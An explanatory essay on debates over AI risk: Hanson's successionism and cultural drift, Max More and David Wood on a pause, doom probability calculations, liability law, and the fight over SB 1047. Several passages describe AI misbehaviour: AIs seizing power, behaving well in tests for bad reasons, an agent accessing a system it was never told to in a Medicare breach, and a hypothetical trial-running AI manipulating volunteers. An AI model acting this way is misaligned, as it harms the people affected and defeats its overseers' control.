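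Carlsmith then restated Hanson's charge as an argument. People fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill everyone or seize power, and more likely to have values that would leave the future almost worthless. According to the argument, neither belief is true, so the extra fear is arbitrary favouritism towards one's own group. The conclusion depends on the claim that both beliefs are false, which Hanson can support by arguing either that AIs will be more like us than the worriers expect or that future humans will be less like us.

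Carlsmith thought the first claim needed more argument. Companies will train AIs to fit into human jobs, but that doesn't mean the AIs will have human values. He also thought Hanson couldn't take it for granted that laws would still protect people once AIs held most of the physical power.

He found the second claim more interesting and granted it for the sake of argument. If human values, left alone, would drift until our descendants built a world we would find worthless even after fully understanding it, then anyone who cares about the future has a reason to steer human descendants as well as AIs. Hanson meant his comparison to ease worry about AIs, but it could equally be a reason to worry about people.

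Hanson usually answers that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values for us. Carlsmith replied that this is a poor test, because almost any creature, even one that wanted to maximise suffering, is glad that nobody replaced it with a different one. A better test is whether the Greeks themselves would be glad after careful thought. Perhaps Aristotle would be, if someone could persuade him that slavery is wrong. Hanson can't easily say this because he denies that reason had much to do with the change in values. He seems to think that the Greeks would be horrified by us even after careful thought, but that they were still right to leave us alone.

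Carlsmith also did not accept that shaping future minds amounts to brainwashing them. He argued that if somebody diverts a rolling boulder from a button that would create one person to a button that would create another, they have not tampered with the first person's mind. He still felt uneasy about deciding who will exist, and credited Hanson with noticing that unease.

Carlsmith's essay is most useful for a distinction he makes almost in passing between two problems in alignment, making the future good and what he calls the "notkilleveryone" problem. Drift in human values bears only on the first. Every generation has been succeeded by people with different values. A man whose grandchildren grow up to reject everything he believes in may be sorry, but they haven't wronged him. If they poison him to get his house, they have wronged him, even if they share all his opinions. Hanson doesn't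 defend killing. He expects law and competition to prevent it, so on this point the charge of prejudice is only as strong as his argument about property.

One reader of the essay thought Carlsmith had missed part of the charge, which is that people imagine AIs as a single team. Clever people could gang up on everyone else, but they don't, because they have little in common apart from being clever. This is a good objection to stories in which all AIs revolt together. But clever people also have less clever parents, friends and colleagues, and AIs might have no such ties to humans.

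### How far human values can drift

In the conversations that Lantz paraphrased, Katja Grace and Zvi Mowshowitz questioned Hanson's first premise. Grace, an AI researcher, suggested that a few core values, such as enjoying one's life, have stayed much the same, perhaps because humans are a particular kind of animal. Hanson answered that the ancients cared much less about happiness than we do. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who thinks it will probably destroy everything of value, expected an average ancient Greek to get over the shock of the modern world and approve of most of it. He said he would be mostly fine with a galaxy run on the values of China in 2000 BC. Hanson said visitors from the past would be upset that we have given up their gods, talk back to our elders, and put romance above duty to family.

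The anthropologists' evidence partly supports Hanson. It shows that people can disagree violently about marriage, war and religion. But all those people had human bodies, long childhoods and the same basic emotions, so it can't show what happens without them. AIs learn a great deal of our culture from human writing, although they have none of the biology that has limited every human culture so far. Hanson's argument is stronger when he adds that genetic engineering and mind-reading could loosen those limits in humans too. His comparison works best for descendants who have altered their own brains, and many people would find them frightening as well.

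Grace and Hanson also disagreed about consciousness. Grace did not want a future full of processes that make a number go up and feel nothing. Hanson replied that if customers care whether AIs have experiences, they will pay for it, perhaps 5% extra for an assistant or a cook. He added that the easiest way to make an AI seem conscious may be to make it conscious. Grace suspected that some customers would prefer an assistant who felt nothing. As Hanson acknowledges, nobody knows how to check whether an AI is conscious. This is a serious problem for a plan to leave the future to AIs, because if they feel nothing, nobody will be there to enjoy it.

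The other two premises have a different weakness. Hanson assumes that faster growth will keep bringing faster changes in values, as it did when people did all the work. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* points out that institutions have always had to delegate to humans, whose goals often differ from the institution's. If AIs could do every task an institution needs to survive, and developers could make them reliably loyal, the institution might keep the same goals for a very long time. Drift would then no longer be inevitable, and the values people give the first such systems would matter much more.

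### Speed and the people alive to see it

In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson wrote that we should accept roughly as much change in the values of digital minds as human values would have gone through without them, even if that change happens much sooner.

The speed of change matters to the people who live through it. If a thousand years of change is spread over forty generations, each lives through a fortieth of it, keeps what it likes, and usually hands over power by growing old. If the same change happens in ten years, one generation has to live through all of it. Its skills lose their value, and people who share few of its values start writing the laws it depends on. The faster transition could be much crueller even if it led to the same end point. A fast future isn't wrong in itself, and fast growth could pay for generous help, but people still have a reason unrelated to prejudice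 to fear sudden change more than slow change.

### Explaining a fear and refuting it

Even if Hanson is right that fear of AI comes from an old suspicion of outsiders, that doesn't make AI less dangerous. Fear of snakes is probably inherited too, and some snakes are venomous. If people would fear AIs whether or not AIs were dangerous, their fear isn't evidence either way, and the probability of danger depends on the other evidence.

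Hanson partly concedes this when he discusses himself. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, he wrote that being on the autistic spectrum plausibly makes him less horrified by strange ways of thinking, but added that "this doesn't obviously make me wrong". He is right, and being more horrified doesn't obviously make his opponents wrong either.

The psychological explanation counts against people whose only argument is a feeling of horror. Hanson thinks moral philosophy has mostly taught people to trust such feelings less, especially when they favour one's own group. But the explanation doesn't address the argument that an AI may behave well in tests for bad reasons, which would be just as strong if everyone liked AIs. Hanson said that even if he felt more partial to humans, he would still think it too early to regulate AI strongly. His reason was his old argument about foom, which is better than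 the psychological explanation.

### A successor must be adaptive

Hanson had long seen a bright future, though not always for biological humans. Over the next two years he became much gloomier, mainly about people. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* describes this change and quotes him as saying "I can't stay loyal to my culture".

Hanson came to this view through birth rates, as he told an interviewer, Ivan, in *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*. Standard growth models imply that innovation slows to a stop when population falls. Hanson looked for the causes of falling fertility and found half a dozen cultural trends, all lowering birth rates. He concluded that cultural evolution itself had broken.

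His explanation treats each culture as a point in a huge space of possible ways to live. Only one region of this space is adaptive, meaning that cultures grow inside it and shrink outside it. The region moves as technology changes, and cultures wander at random. Some cultures will stay inside the region if there are many of them, they wander slowly, the region moves slowly, and those that leave it die quickly.

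Hanson says all four conditions held in 1700. The world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures of about a thousand people each. They tried hard not to change, the economy doubled about once in a thousand years, and famine or war soon destroyed villages with bad habits. Governments then forced the villages into one or two hundred nations, whose elites have since become much alike. Rich and peaceful cultures rarely die. Songs and gadgets still improve because people can copy them one at a time, but norms that a whole society must share can improve only if societies differ and some of them fail.

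In *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, Hanson estimated that the present world had about seventy more years' worth of innovation left. He thought fast-growing religious groups such as the Amish would replace it after a few centuries. A group of one million that doubles every twenty years passes a billion in two hundred years. But it would have to keep its birth rate and nearly all its children throughout, which would be hard for any culture if Hanson's own account of cultural drift is right. He calls the diagnosis plausible, "though not obviously" right.

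He now thought AIs were the most likely cure for cultural drift. He expected them to earn subsistence wages, which would bring back harsh selection because AIs with bad norms would go broke and disappear. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* he hoped that people would allow freer capitalism among AIs than among themselves. This could fail if people loved AIs enough to shield them from competition, or feared them enough to tie them to human culture by "aligning" them. He described continued drift as a neglected downside of AI safety.

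This fits badly with what Hanson said in 2023, when he reassured people that AIs would inherit our laughter, friendship and law. Now he wanted AIs to evolve away from our culture because he thought it was failing. Harsh selection keeps whatever succeeds, and one reader asked why anybody would want more adaptive AIs when the obvious adaptation was to cut humans out. Hanson answered worries of this kind by saying that farmers didn't exterminate all foragers. Another reader replied that the foragers who survived mostly lived where farmers couldn't reach them or didn't want the land. Hanson also accuses others of caring too little about digital minds, but his own plan works only if a great many of them fail and die poor.

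In 2025 Hanson discussed these ideas on Daniel Faggella's podcast, which asks guests what kind of mind would deserve to come after humanity. *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, Faggella's notes to the interview, reports Hanson's warning that the present world order will probably collapse and give way to something more adaptive unless it changes course radically. Faggella summed up the previous guest Carlsmith's choice of successor as a wiser civilisation with AI's help.

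Hanson is right that a successor has to be able to last. *A case against successionism for galaxy brain Gavin* presents a thought experiment in which a new kind of ant replaces all the others. The new ants are as clever as pigeons but have no instinct to dig nests or feed their young, so they soon die out and leave no ants at all. Intelligence alone is not enough, which is also a reason not to hand the world to minds that have never had to keep a society going. But the ability to last isn't enough either, since malaria is very well adapted and would not be a worthy successor.

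Hanson wants more than survival. He told the podcast host Geoff Nielsen, in *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, that he doesn't much care whether the future shares all his values, but hopes it will contain far more lives that are about as content or meaningful as most human lives have been. Competition doesn't guarantee such lives, because selection would favour miserable AIs over contented ones if the miserable ones worked slightly harder.

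Hanson has since moved closer to his critics on one point. In *The End of Culture* he judged that the most promising way to fix human drift is to replace accidental selection with "deliberate steering". If people may deliberately steer their own culture, it is hard to see why they shouldn't also steer the values of the first AIs, and the question becomes which values to steer them toward. Forethought has published a proposal to hand power to AIs that weigh moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities because of them, rather than to whatever mix of humans and AIs happens to emerge. Hanson has reason to doubt that this would work, since he thinks arguments have seldom done much to change anyone's values.

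## Max More's reply to AI doom, June 2023

Hanson was willing to leave the future to AIs, but Max More was more concerned with people already alive, who he thought had a great deal to lose if governments held AI back. He attacked the pause letter in the spring of 2023, and in June he published a longer essay, "Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity", weighing the possible gains from AI against the danger. He uses "existential opportunity" to mean a gain, such as the end of ageing, that is as large as the loss in an existential risk. David Wood (2023), a futurist who helps to run a foundation for research on ageing, replied on 23 June in *The rise of AI*. He wanted much the same future as More but thought the route more dangerous. More answered three days later and admitted that he had been uneasy about one of his own arguments.

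### The case against waiting

More's spring post, "Against AI Doomerism, For AI Progress", contains most of his practical reasons. Lincoln Cannon's *AI Apocalypse* (2023) quotes him calling the six-month moratorium "a terrible idea" and tougher measures even worse, "especially bombing data centers and jailing people for working on AI". More presumably had Yudkowsky's *Time* article in mind, since the pause letter proposed neither.

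More doubted that a pause would hold, because he thought China and Russia were unlikely to comply and might use the time to catch up. This is a strong objection to a pause that only American laboratories observe, but a weaker one to the pause proposed in the letter, which was meant to be verifiable and to include every key developer. The letter had no plan, however, for persuading China. More suggested that companies should instead keep some of their research confidential, so that hostile groups couldn't copy it quickly. That proposal is in some tension with his wish for reasonable transparency in the industry, though a company could perhaps satisfy both by publishing its test results and keeping its training methods confidential.

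More also warned of a "hardware overhang". Chip makers would keep producing better and cheaper chips during a pause, so when it ended, laboratories could jump straight to a much larger model without building the ones in between. He thought steady progress might be safer. How much this matters depends on the length of the pause. Suppose the largest training run a laboratory can afford doubles every six months. Its first run after a six-month pause could be twice the size of its last one, and after a four-year pause it could be 256 times as large. The overhang is therefore a minor objection to the pause the letter asked for, but a serious one to a long shutdown that eventually ends, unless the shutdown also reduces spending on chips.

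More doubted that a superintelligence would be likely to harm people. One of his reasons was comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI can do 100 translations or 50 tax returns in an hour, and an accountant can do two of either. To do one tax return, the AI gives up two translations and the accountant gives up one, so both gain if they trade a tax return for one and a half translations. But at that rate an hour of the accountant's work buys only three translations, worth about six cents if the AI costs $2 an hour to run. The AI has a reason to keep the accountant alive, but a very small one if it could put her land and electricity to better use.

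More argued that even if people had no comparative advantage, there would probably be many AIs with conflicting goals, and he thought the threat of a single ruling AI was greatly exaggerated. Later, on his blog dw2, Wood called it naive to trust superintelligences to keep each other in check. He expected them to fear attack, especially if one might soon gain a brief advantage, and to put their own safety ahead of human needs. Rivalry could well stop any one AI from ruling everyone, but people might still not survive a war between several AIs.

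More accepted some limits. He opposed connecting powerful AI to potentially dangerous systems and preferred special-purpose AI to general AI. Developers have since done nearly the opposite, building general-purpose models into agents that act on other people's systems, as the Medicare breach showed. A law based on More's preference would have restricted the leading laboratories for much longer than the proposed six-month pause.

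Cannon, who writes about religion and transhumanism, thought Yudkowsky was probably right that AI would destroy humanity, unless a friendly superintelligence already exists, as he hopes on religious grounds. He still rejected the moratorium because he expected secretive projects to continue, and he wanted power spread more widely instead.

### What a delay would cost

More's main complaint about the pause was that it would delay medical progress, above all in life extension, which he had worked on for decades. In 1986 he started a cryonics organisation in England, which aimed to preserve people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that later medicine could revive them. He became chief executive of a larger one, the Alcor Life Extension Foundation, in January 2011, as he announced on his blog. Someone who expects medicine to defeat ageing eventually, and has seen many people die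 before it could, will naturally judge a delay by how many people die during it.

An existential opportunity may be as large as an existential risk, but humanity can delay a superintelligence by ten years and still use it to end ageing. It can't try again if it builds a bad one and dies out. A seventy-year-old may die during the delay, though, and her loss would then be as final for her as extinction. More's comparison is therefore much more convincing to someone who adds up the losses of people alive today than to someone who considers humanity as a whole.

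Wood later argued that funding anti-ageing experiments on middle-aged mice is one way to reduce the risk from AI. If researchers can make real progress against ageing with existing biotechnology and today's AI, people will have less reason to gamble on superintelligence. Wood's foundation plans a second round of tests called Robust Mouse Rejuvenation, meant to show a significant increase in how long the mice live and stay healthy. The experiments may fail, and treatments that work in mice often don't work in people, but the research would be worth doing even if AI were harmless.

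More has become less hopeful about the technology that the letter would have paused. Prisco's *A conversation with Max More* reports that More doubts today's language models will lead to superintelligence or solve ageing in the near future. If he is right, a pause in 2023 would have delayed fewer cures than he feared, but it would also have prevented less danger.

### A six-month pause under the ten rules

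The first of the proactionary principle's ten rules counts against the letter, though not all the others do, because the letter puts the burden of proof on developers. Its signatories wanted developers to hold off on powerful systems until people had good reason to expect benefits and to think the dangers were under control. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected that this amounts to demanding nearly perfect foresight. That overstates the demand, since a drug regulator can be confident about a new medicine after good trials without foreseeing everything. But there was no agreed set of trials for AI in 2023, so a developer could not have known how to meet the letter's standard.

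The second rule calls for the best objective methods. More (2006), a journal article about regulating nanotechnology, asked people to rely on science rather than popular fears. An official following this advice would want to know how likely a disaster was and how much a six-month delay would reduce that likelihood. The letter gave neither figure. More could not have supplied good ones either. In the forecasting study that prompted Hanson's conversations, AI experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the likelihood of extreme catastrophe differed by a factor of ten.

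Other rules require the official to consider every option and its indirect effects, including the medical research that a pause would delay. The official must also treat natural and technological risks alike, so a plague that AI could help stop counts as much as one that AI could help make. The rule about respecting people's different values is less useful here than it was for the engineered rice, because a worried shopper can buy a different brand, but nobody can opt out of living with superintelligence or under a worldwide pause.

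The last rule, on review, favours the letter. Unlike Yudkowsky's indefinite shutdown, a six-month pause has an end date, and its supporters would have to argue for any extension. More had written in 2010 that precaution, by halting activity, "reduces learning and reinforces uncertainty", and he recommended what the organisational theorist Karl Weick called "looking while leaping". But during the proposed pause, researchers could have kept studying GPT-4 and every smaller model, about which there was still plenty to learn.

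The arguments so far could favor or oppose a pause, depending on what harm the official has in mind. Suppose the pause delays medicines that would have saved a million people. If the danger is a faulty AI that might kill 10,000 people before engineers fix it, the pause is worthwhile only if it prevents at least a hundred such accidents. People can learn from these accidents and repair most of the damage, so a narrower measure, such as keeping the AI away from hospital equipment, would almost certainly be better. If the danger is the death of all eight billion people, the pause breaks even if it lowers the chance of that by 1 in 8,000, or about 0.01 percentage points. An even smaller reduction would be enough for anyone who also cares about future generations.

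In the same 2010 series of posts, More argued that irreversibility alone doesn't make a change significant. He was thinking of the environment, where people can reverse most changes at some cost and can often live with the rest. But extinction is as significant as any harm could be, so that argument doesn't help his case here. He could still say that a 1-in-8,000 difference falls below the undefined threshold in his seventh rule.

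His better reply is that a pause might make extinction more likely. If only the careful laboratories stop, or if an overhang produces a sudden jump in ability, the pause could do harm on both sides of the calculation. This reply doesn't depend on a threshold, but it requires evidence that other countries would cheat and that the jump would be large. With a pause of only six months, both effects and the benefit are unlikely to be very large.

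The two sides may disagree less about principle than their rhetoric suggests. In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, Kaivanto (2025) argues that moderate versions of the two principles are compatible when applied to AI, because both require policymakers to count everything lost by wrongly blocking something useful. People who accept these versions would still have to estimate how likely disaster is, and for that More turned to another writer's calculation.

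### Multiplying the conditions for doom

The calculation came from Rohit Krishnan, who writes the blog Strange Loop Canon. In 1961 the astronomer Frank Drake estimated the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying estimates of how common their requirements were, such as a star with planets and a planet that can support life. Krishnan's *Artificial General Intelligence and how (much) to worry about it* applies the same method to dangerous AI.

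More's list, as Wood quotes it, has eight conditions. The AI must have real intelligence, act as an agent and be able to act in the world. It must be uncontrollable, unique and self-improving. It must also have an alien morality and deceive people. Krishnan's original had a ninth condition, that the AI develops fast. If every condition is necessary and they are all independent, the chance of doom is their product:

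*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₈

Assume the eight conditions are independent. If each has a 50% chance, *P* is 0.5^8, or about 0.4%. If each has a 90% chance, *P* is 0.9^8, or about 43%. A disagreement that sounds fairly modest for each condition becomes a hundredfold disagreement about the result. In the comments on Strange Loop Canon, for example, one reader puts Krishnan's result at about 0.25%, then goes through much the same factors and arrives at roughly 40%.

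Krishnan treated the conditions as independent because an AI can meet one without meeting another. For example, it might improve itself slowly, or deceive people and still be controllable. But this shows only that the conditions are different. A single ability, such as great intelligence, could make several of them more likely at once, as with Hanson's seven assumptions about foom.

The effect can be very large. Suppose there is an even chance that the first superintelligence is far beyond human ability. If it is, each of the eight conditions is 90% likely, and if it isn't, each is 10% likely. Each condition considered alone is still 50% likely, but the chance that all eight hold is about half of 43%, or 22%. That is more than fifty times what it would be if the conditions were independent.

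Krishnan accepted that correlations rise in extreme cases, which he called a major lesson from finance. He said his equation was about an AI smart enough to be dangerous, not one so far ahead that people would be like dust to it, but many of the people he was answering worry about the second kind. He also told readers who thought a condition followed from the others to set it at 100%. This correction is sensible, but it removes much of the reassurance.

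Some of the conditions may not be necessary either. One reader pointed out that several AIs could destroy humanity together, so the AI need not be unique, and that a very capable one need not improve itself. Companies also keep building new systems. If the 0.4% applied separately to each of them, and a company trained a new one every week, the chance of at least one disaster within a year would be nearly one in five. Successive models are too similar for their risks to be entirely separate, but an estimate for a single AI still omits the risk from the others.

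Multiplying probabilities can also make survival look almost impossible. A reader of Krishnan's post listed six things that would have to go right, including that the developers recognise the problem, solve it and stop anyone else from causing a disaster the following week. At 50% each, humanity's chance of survival is 1.6%. Another reader adapted an argument by Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, and multiplied the probabilities of seven steps to get a 0.02% chance. This reader didn't believe the number, but offered it to show how easily the format can favour whichever side writes the list.

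Krishnan replied that engineers, doctors and financial analysts multiply probabilities all the time, and that people can do it badly without the method being wrong. He is right, provided that each probability takes the earlier conditions as given and the list covers every way to reach the outcome. One of his critics suggested a tree with separate branches. If an AI has a 75% chance of being an agent, an agent has a 60% chance of causing doom, and a non-agent has a 20% chance, then the total is

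(0.75 × 0.6) + (0.25 × 0.2) = 50%

The numbers are invented, like nearly all numbers in this debate. The tree is still an improvement, because it allows for AIs that fail one of the conditions but could still do harm.

Writing out his equation made Krishnan much more sympathetic to people who worry about AI, whose concerns had seemed silly to him at first.

### Wood's third way

Wood made three objections to More's essay. One was that More had offered only a choice between stopping AI out of fear and hurrying toward its benefits. Wood compared this to travellers who see a fertile valley and shining mountains beyond a river that may contain alligators. They can turn back, rush in, or look for a place to build a bridge. He called the third option responsible development and thought it was the most likely way to get the benefits More wanted.

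Hardly anyone objects to building a bridge, so much depends on what the builders would have to do. Elsewhere on dw2, Wood discussed requiring a special licence to buy large quantities of the most advanced chips. He expected such a rule to help for only a few years, because better algorithms need less hardware and powerful hardware gets easier to make. He also understood why More dwelt on the benefits. In other dw2 material, he warned that people who hear only "pause" or "sacrifice" are likely to rebel, and that those who know AI might end ageing won't give that up easily.

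Wood's second objection was to the multiplication. An AI could cause a catastrophe because someone had hacked it, because it had a design flaw, because it met conditions that its makers hadn't foreseen, or because it interacted badly with other AIs. More's eight conditions describe only one kind of failure. When any of several failures is enough, their probabilities add up. Four independent routes with a 5% chance each give

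1 − 0.95^4 ≈ 19%

This is slightly less than the 20% from simple addition because more than one failure may happen.

But Wood then said that adverse developments in two or more of his factors would together cause the catastrophe, which brings back some of the multiplication. If four factors each have an independent 5% chance of going wrong and at least two must do so, the chance of catastrophe is about 1.4%, compared with 19% if one failure were enough. With twenty such factors it is 26%, because there are many more possible pairs. So Wood's argument works only if some failures are fatal by themselves or there is a long list of things that can go wrong together.

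Wood's third objection concerned regulation. More had written that precautionary rules forbid trial and error and treat innovations as "guilty until proven innocent". Wood answered that rules can distinguish harm from ruin. People can let a local failure happen and learn from it, he argued, but they need to be much more careful beforehand when a failure could be global and final.

The ten rules leave this distinction unclear, and Wood's version is simpler to apply. But people can't always tell in advance which failures would be ruinous. Almost any general-purpose model might contribute to ruin in some imaginable way, and if officials treat every one as ruinous, they end up with the strong precaution that More opposed.

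### More's answer of 26 June

More rejected the charge of binary thinking. He wrote that he was not asking for the benefits as fast as possible without safety measures, and that he couldn't see how Wood had read him that way. The essay's last part had proposed several measures that would slow AI down compared with doing nothing. He said that if he had wanted speed regardless of risk, he would have called for AI companies to be exempt from liability, but he had called for the opposite. The proactionary principle starts with a presumption in favour of innovation, but is also meant to help people find the right amount of caution.

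More was clearly right about his own position on this point. He and Wood both wanted powerful AI with safeguards, but they disagreed about whether a developer should need permission beforehand or pay for the damage afterwards. Neither man's label for the other describes that disagreement well.

Wood's second objection worried him more. More wrote that he had been "uneasy about the multiplicative approach" and had ended up avoiding it. After explaining Krishnan's method, he had listed his own obstacles to an AI disaster without multiplying them. He still considered this mostly appropriate for the specific scenario of AI doom. For the whole range of AI risks, he agreed that Wood's additive approach made a lot of sense, and he wondered how much they really disagreed.

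Dropping the multiplication was wise, but a list of obstacles without numbers is compatible with either a 0.4% or a 43% chance of doom. The list is a reminder of what would have to happen. How comforting it is depends on how hard each obstacle is to overcome and whether the same ability would let an AI overcome several of them.

Limiting the list to one scenario also makes it less useful against the extinction statement, which did not specify a route. People could die out after an AI suddenly escapes everyone's control, or through a slow takeover of the economy, a war fought by AIs, or a new virus that somebody designs with an AI's help. The probability of each route is the product of the probabilities of its conditions, and the total risk is roughly the sum across routes. If the scenario on More's list has a 0.4% chance and three other independent routes have a 2% chance each, the total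 is about 6%, very little of which comes from his scenario.

More accepted that readers could have misjudged the scope of his list because most of its sample measures concerned the doom scenario, and he promised to clarify it. Wood had closed by proposing deeper study of ruinous failures, of unprecedented dangers, and of when regulation in other industries had succeeded or failed. More found none of these proposals incompatible with his own, though the two men were furthest apart on the last.

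### Courts instead of a Department of AI

Max More particularly wanted to avoid what he called a central Department of AI, which he thought was what most people first imagine when they think of regulation. He wrote that regulation under such a department is practically always harmful, and gave America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission as an example. Marginal Revolution's *No Doing, No Learning* (2026) explains that voters might not object because most people never learn what they lost when rules prevent an industry from ever existing.

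He also recommended the work of Gordon Tullock, an economist who studied officials as people with interests of their own. Officials may lose their careers for approving a product that kills someone, but they rarely hear from the people a delayed product would have saved. Agencies can also suffer regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the agency meant to supervise it. In his 2006 article, More feared that global regulation could impose the most restrictive policy on everybody. He added that regulation would do little about terrorists, since they would not submit their devices for approval.

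These dangers are real, but they have different effects. A timid regulator is too strict, whereas a captured one usually goes easy on established companies and makes life hard for newcomers. Central agencies can also do well. Aviation authorities must certify an airliner before it carries passengers, and flying has become extremely safe. But that success depended on many small lessons from crashes, so it is weaker evidence about a technology whose first disaster might leave no chance to learn from it.

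More would hold AI companies and users accountable mainly through existing law. Suppose a hospital buys an AI that recommends doses of medicine, and a fault injures several patients. Under liability law, the patients can sue the developer, and perhaps the hospital. The contract between the developer and the hospital may settle how they divide the cost. A recall takes the faulty version out of use. An insurer that has to pay will charge more next time or insist on better tests. These remedies don't require anyone to decide in advance whether dosing software in general is safe.

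Each tool has gaps. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but can't recall downloaded copies. Contract law does little for people who never signed a contract, and companies often use contracts to limit what they owe. Insurers need to estimate how likely a loss is, and they can't use past accidents to do that for a disaster that has never happened.

Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with experimentation*, treat the choice as one of timing. In their model, people run costly experiments to decide whether to introduce an uncertain activity, then keep learning while it is in use and withdraw it if enough bad news arrives. They use the model to compare prior approval, later withdrawal and liability. More relies heavily on learning during use and withdrawing if necessary. That may be best for the dosing software, because use in real hospitals will reveal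 faults that no trial would. For an AI that could kill everyone, withdrawal is useful only if the bad news arrives while people can still act on it.

American law gives More some support. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that liability for wrongful harm applies unless a law says otherwise, and that no law protects software in general. A federal appeals court, for example, did not free the social-media company Snap from liability for a "speed filter". Lawfare adds that product liability concerns defects in the product, so it depends less on knowing what happens inside a secretive company. The Institute for Law & AI is more cautious, expecting existing law to work well in some respects but warning that in others it could punish the wrong people or leave victims with nothing. It wants Congress to make developers strictly liable for attacks on critical infrastructure,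 among other harms.

Courts are now testing this. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) counted a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to deaths, mental distress or a public nuisance. But the Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) reports that courts are unsure whether an AI model is a product, and that developers argue product-liability laws don't apply to them. More allowed for such uncertainty when he wrote that property and contract law should apply "clarified as needed". The institute has drafted a model law that would treat AI as a product.

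The institute behind the pause letter now promotes liability for harm caused by AI, one of the remedies More offered in place of a pause. The letter had also called for liability, so the institute hasn't completely changed its mind. More and the institute could support the same bill and still disagree about whether lawsuits are enough.

Noema gives an example of how far lawsuits might reach. An AI running a clinical trial can't find enough honest volunteers, so it manipulates people into taking a risky drug. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. The developer pays and presumably fixes or shuts down the system, and everyone learns that the system was willing to deceive people to reach its goal. As with Hanson's near misses, courts would learn nothing from a more capable system that avoided such mistakes until it was strong enough to win.

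## How the veterans divided over regulation and acceleration, 2023 to 2024

More was content to let courts restrain AI companies. Others from the Extropian circle wanted much more restraint, or less. Yudkowsky wanted to end large training runs everywhere. Perry Metzger, the computer scientist from the old debates, became chairman of a lobby group that fought new AI laws. Nick Bostrom, who had done more than almost anyone to make concern about AI's dangers respectable, began to worry in 2023 that fear might permanently stop advanced AI.

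### Metzger and the Alliance for the Future

The Alliance for the Future opened in Washington in early 2024 to oppose what it called "the escalating panic around AI". Metzger chaired its board while running an AI start-up, so he had a business interest in the outcome. The other board members were Jon Askonas, who teaches politics at the Catholic University of America, and Guillaume Verdon, founder of the AI hardware company Extropic. Verdon, who writes as Beff Jezos, had helped found effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", a movement that favours building AI as fast as possible. Brian Chau, a former machine-learning engineer, ran the Alliance from day to day.

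In its founding manifesto, the Alliance for the Future opposed new agencies and licences for AI because it expected established companies to use them to shut out competitors. It wanted governments to punish harmful acts, whatever tool the criminal used. If a thief writes a C++ program to defraud people, the police arrest the thief, and nobody punishes other C++ programmers or the language's inventors. The Alliance also argued that AI is a set of statistical methods that nearly every company will use, so regulating it would put officials in charge of everybody's software.

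Electricity also runs through the whole economy, and governments regulate power stations and wiring without managing everything people plug in. A law covering only the companies that train the largest models would be even narrower.

The manifesto has a lot in common with More's case against a Department of AI, but the C++ comparison leaves little room for letting victims sue the developer, a remedy that he and Hanson both wanted. The comparison works well for a fraudster who asks a chatbot for a convincing email, but badly for the Medicare breach. No programming language has ever done by itself what the model did there, which was to access a system nobody had told it to access, and there was no criminal user to arrest.

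### The fight over SB 1047

The Alliance opposed SB 1047, a California bill introduced by State Senator Scott Wiener. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the bill would require developers of powerful models, and the companies that supplied their computing power, to adopt safeguards against "critical harms", and would create a state body to oversee them. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement, was a co-sponsor. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, an industry group's case against the bill, lists the Alliance and Metzger separately among the bill's opponents.

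Chau set out his objections in the newsletter From the New World. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and models that performed as well as those. Wiener said this would spare start-ups. Chau answered that a fixed threshold would cover more companies every year, because computing keeps getting cheaper. If the price halves every two years, a training run that costs $100 million now will cost $25 million in four years.

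He also feared for open models, which anyone can download and alter. The bill made developers responsible for altered copies of their models, and for their models in combination with other software. Chau thought a developer could be liable if its AI wrote a harmless introductory email and a criminal added a link to malicious software. The policy researcher Dean Ball, whom the Chamber of Progress quotes, compared this to prosecuting Ford because bank robbers drove a Mustang. Ball has a point about the robbery, but Ford does have to meet safety standards before it sells the Mustang, and much of SB 1047 concerned precautions of that kind.

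Chau's weakest objection was that the bill would jail developers who failed to predict how people would use their models. Developers had to certify some of their statements under penalty of perjury, but perjury means deliberately swearing to something false, so an honest mistake doesn't count. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) lists the meaning of perjury and which developers the bill covered among several points that opponents got wrong.

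Wiener told Fortune (2024) that SB 1047 was "a light touch, basic safety bill". Legislators still addressed some of the complaints. They limited the bill to models that cost more than $100 million to train, which largely dealt with Chau's point about cheaper computing, and dropped the proposed regulatory division and criminal penalties. These changes did not win over the opponents, and in September Chau and Verdon were among the 228 people who had signed *Open Letter*, an appeal to Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill.

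Newsom vetoed it at the end of the month, and *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* declared "We won!" Newsom's stated reason, partly the opposite of Chau's, was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Large investors, trade associations and prominent academics had also opposed the bill, and it's hard to say whether Metzger's Alliance made any difference. By March 2026 the Alliance's website listed Chau as a former executive director and named no successor, though it still described the organisation as new.

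### More on effective accelerationism

Verdon's movement, e/acc, drew a good deal on the Extropians, and More thought it should have acknowledged this. He published an essay about e/acc on the blog of Biostasis Technologies, a cryonics group, on 29 October 2024 and announced it to his own readers four days later. In his summary, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, he traced the movement's unacknowledged roots to Extropian transhumanism and to several writers on the Singularity. He also found errors in how its founders contrasted it with transhumanism, but concluded that e/acc was "more right than wrong".

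In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff argued that the free market is the best way to find uses for a new technology, and that too much regulation slows progress by limiting the variety of things people try, some of which will work far better than anyone expected. This argument would appeal to More because it is close to the Extropian idea of spontaneous order and to his own belief in learning by acting.

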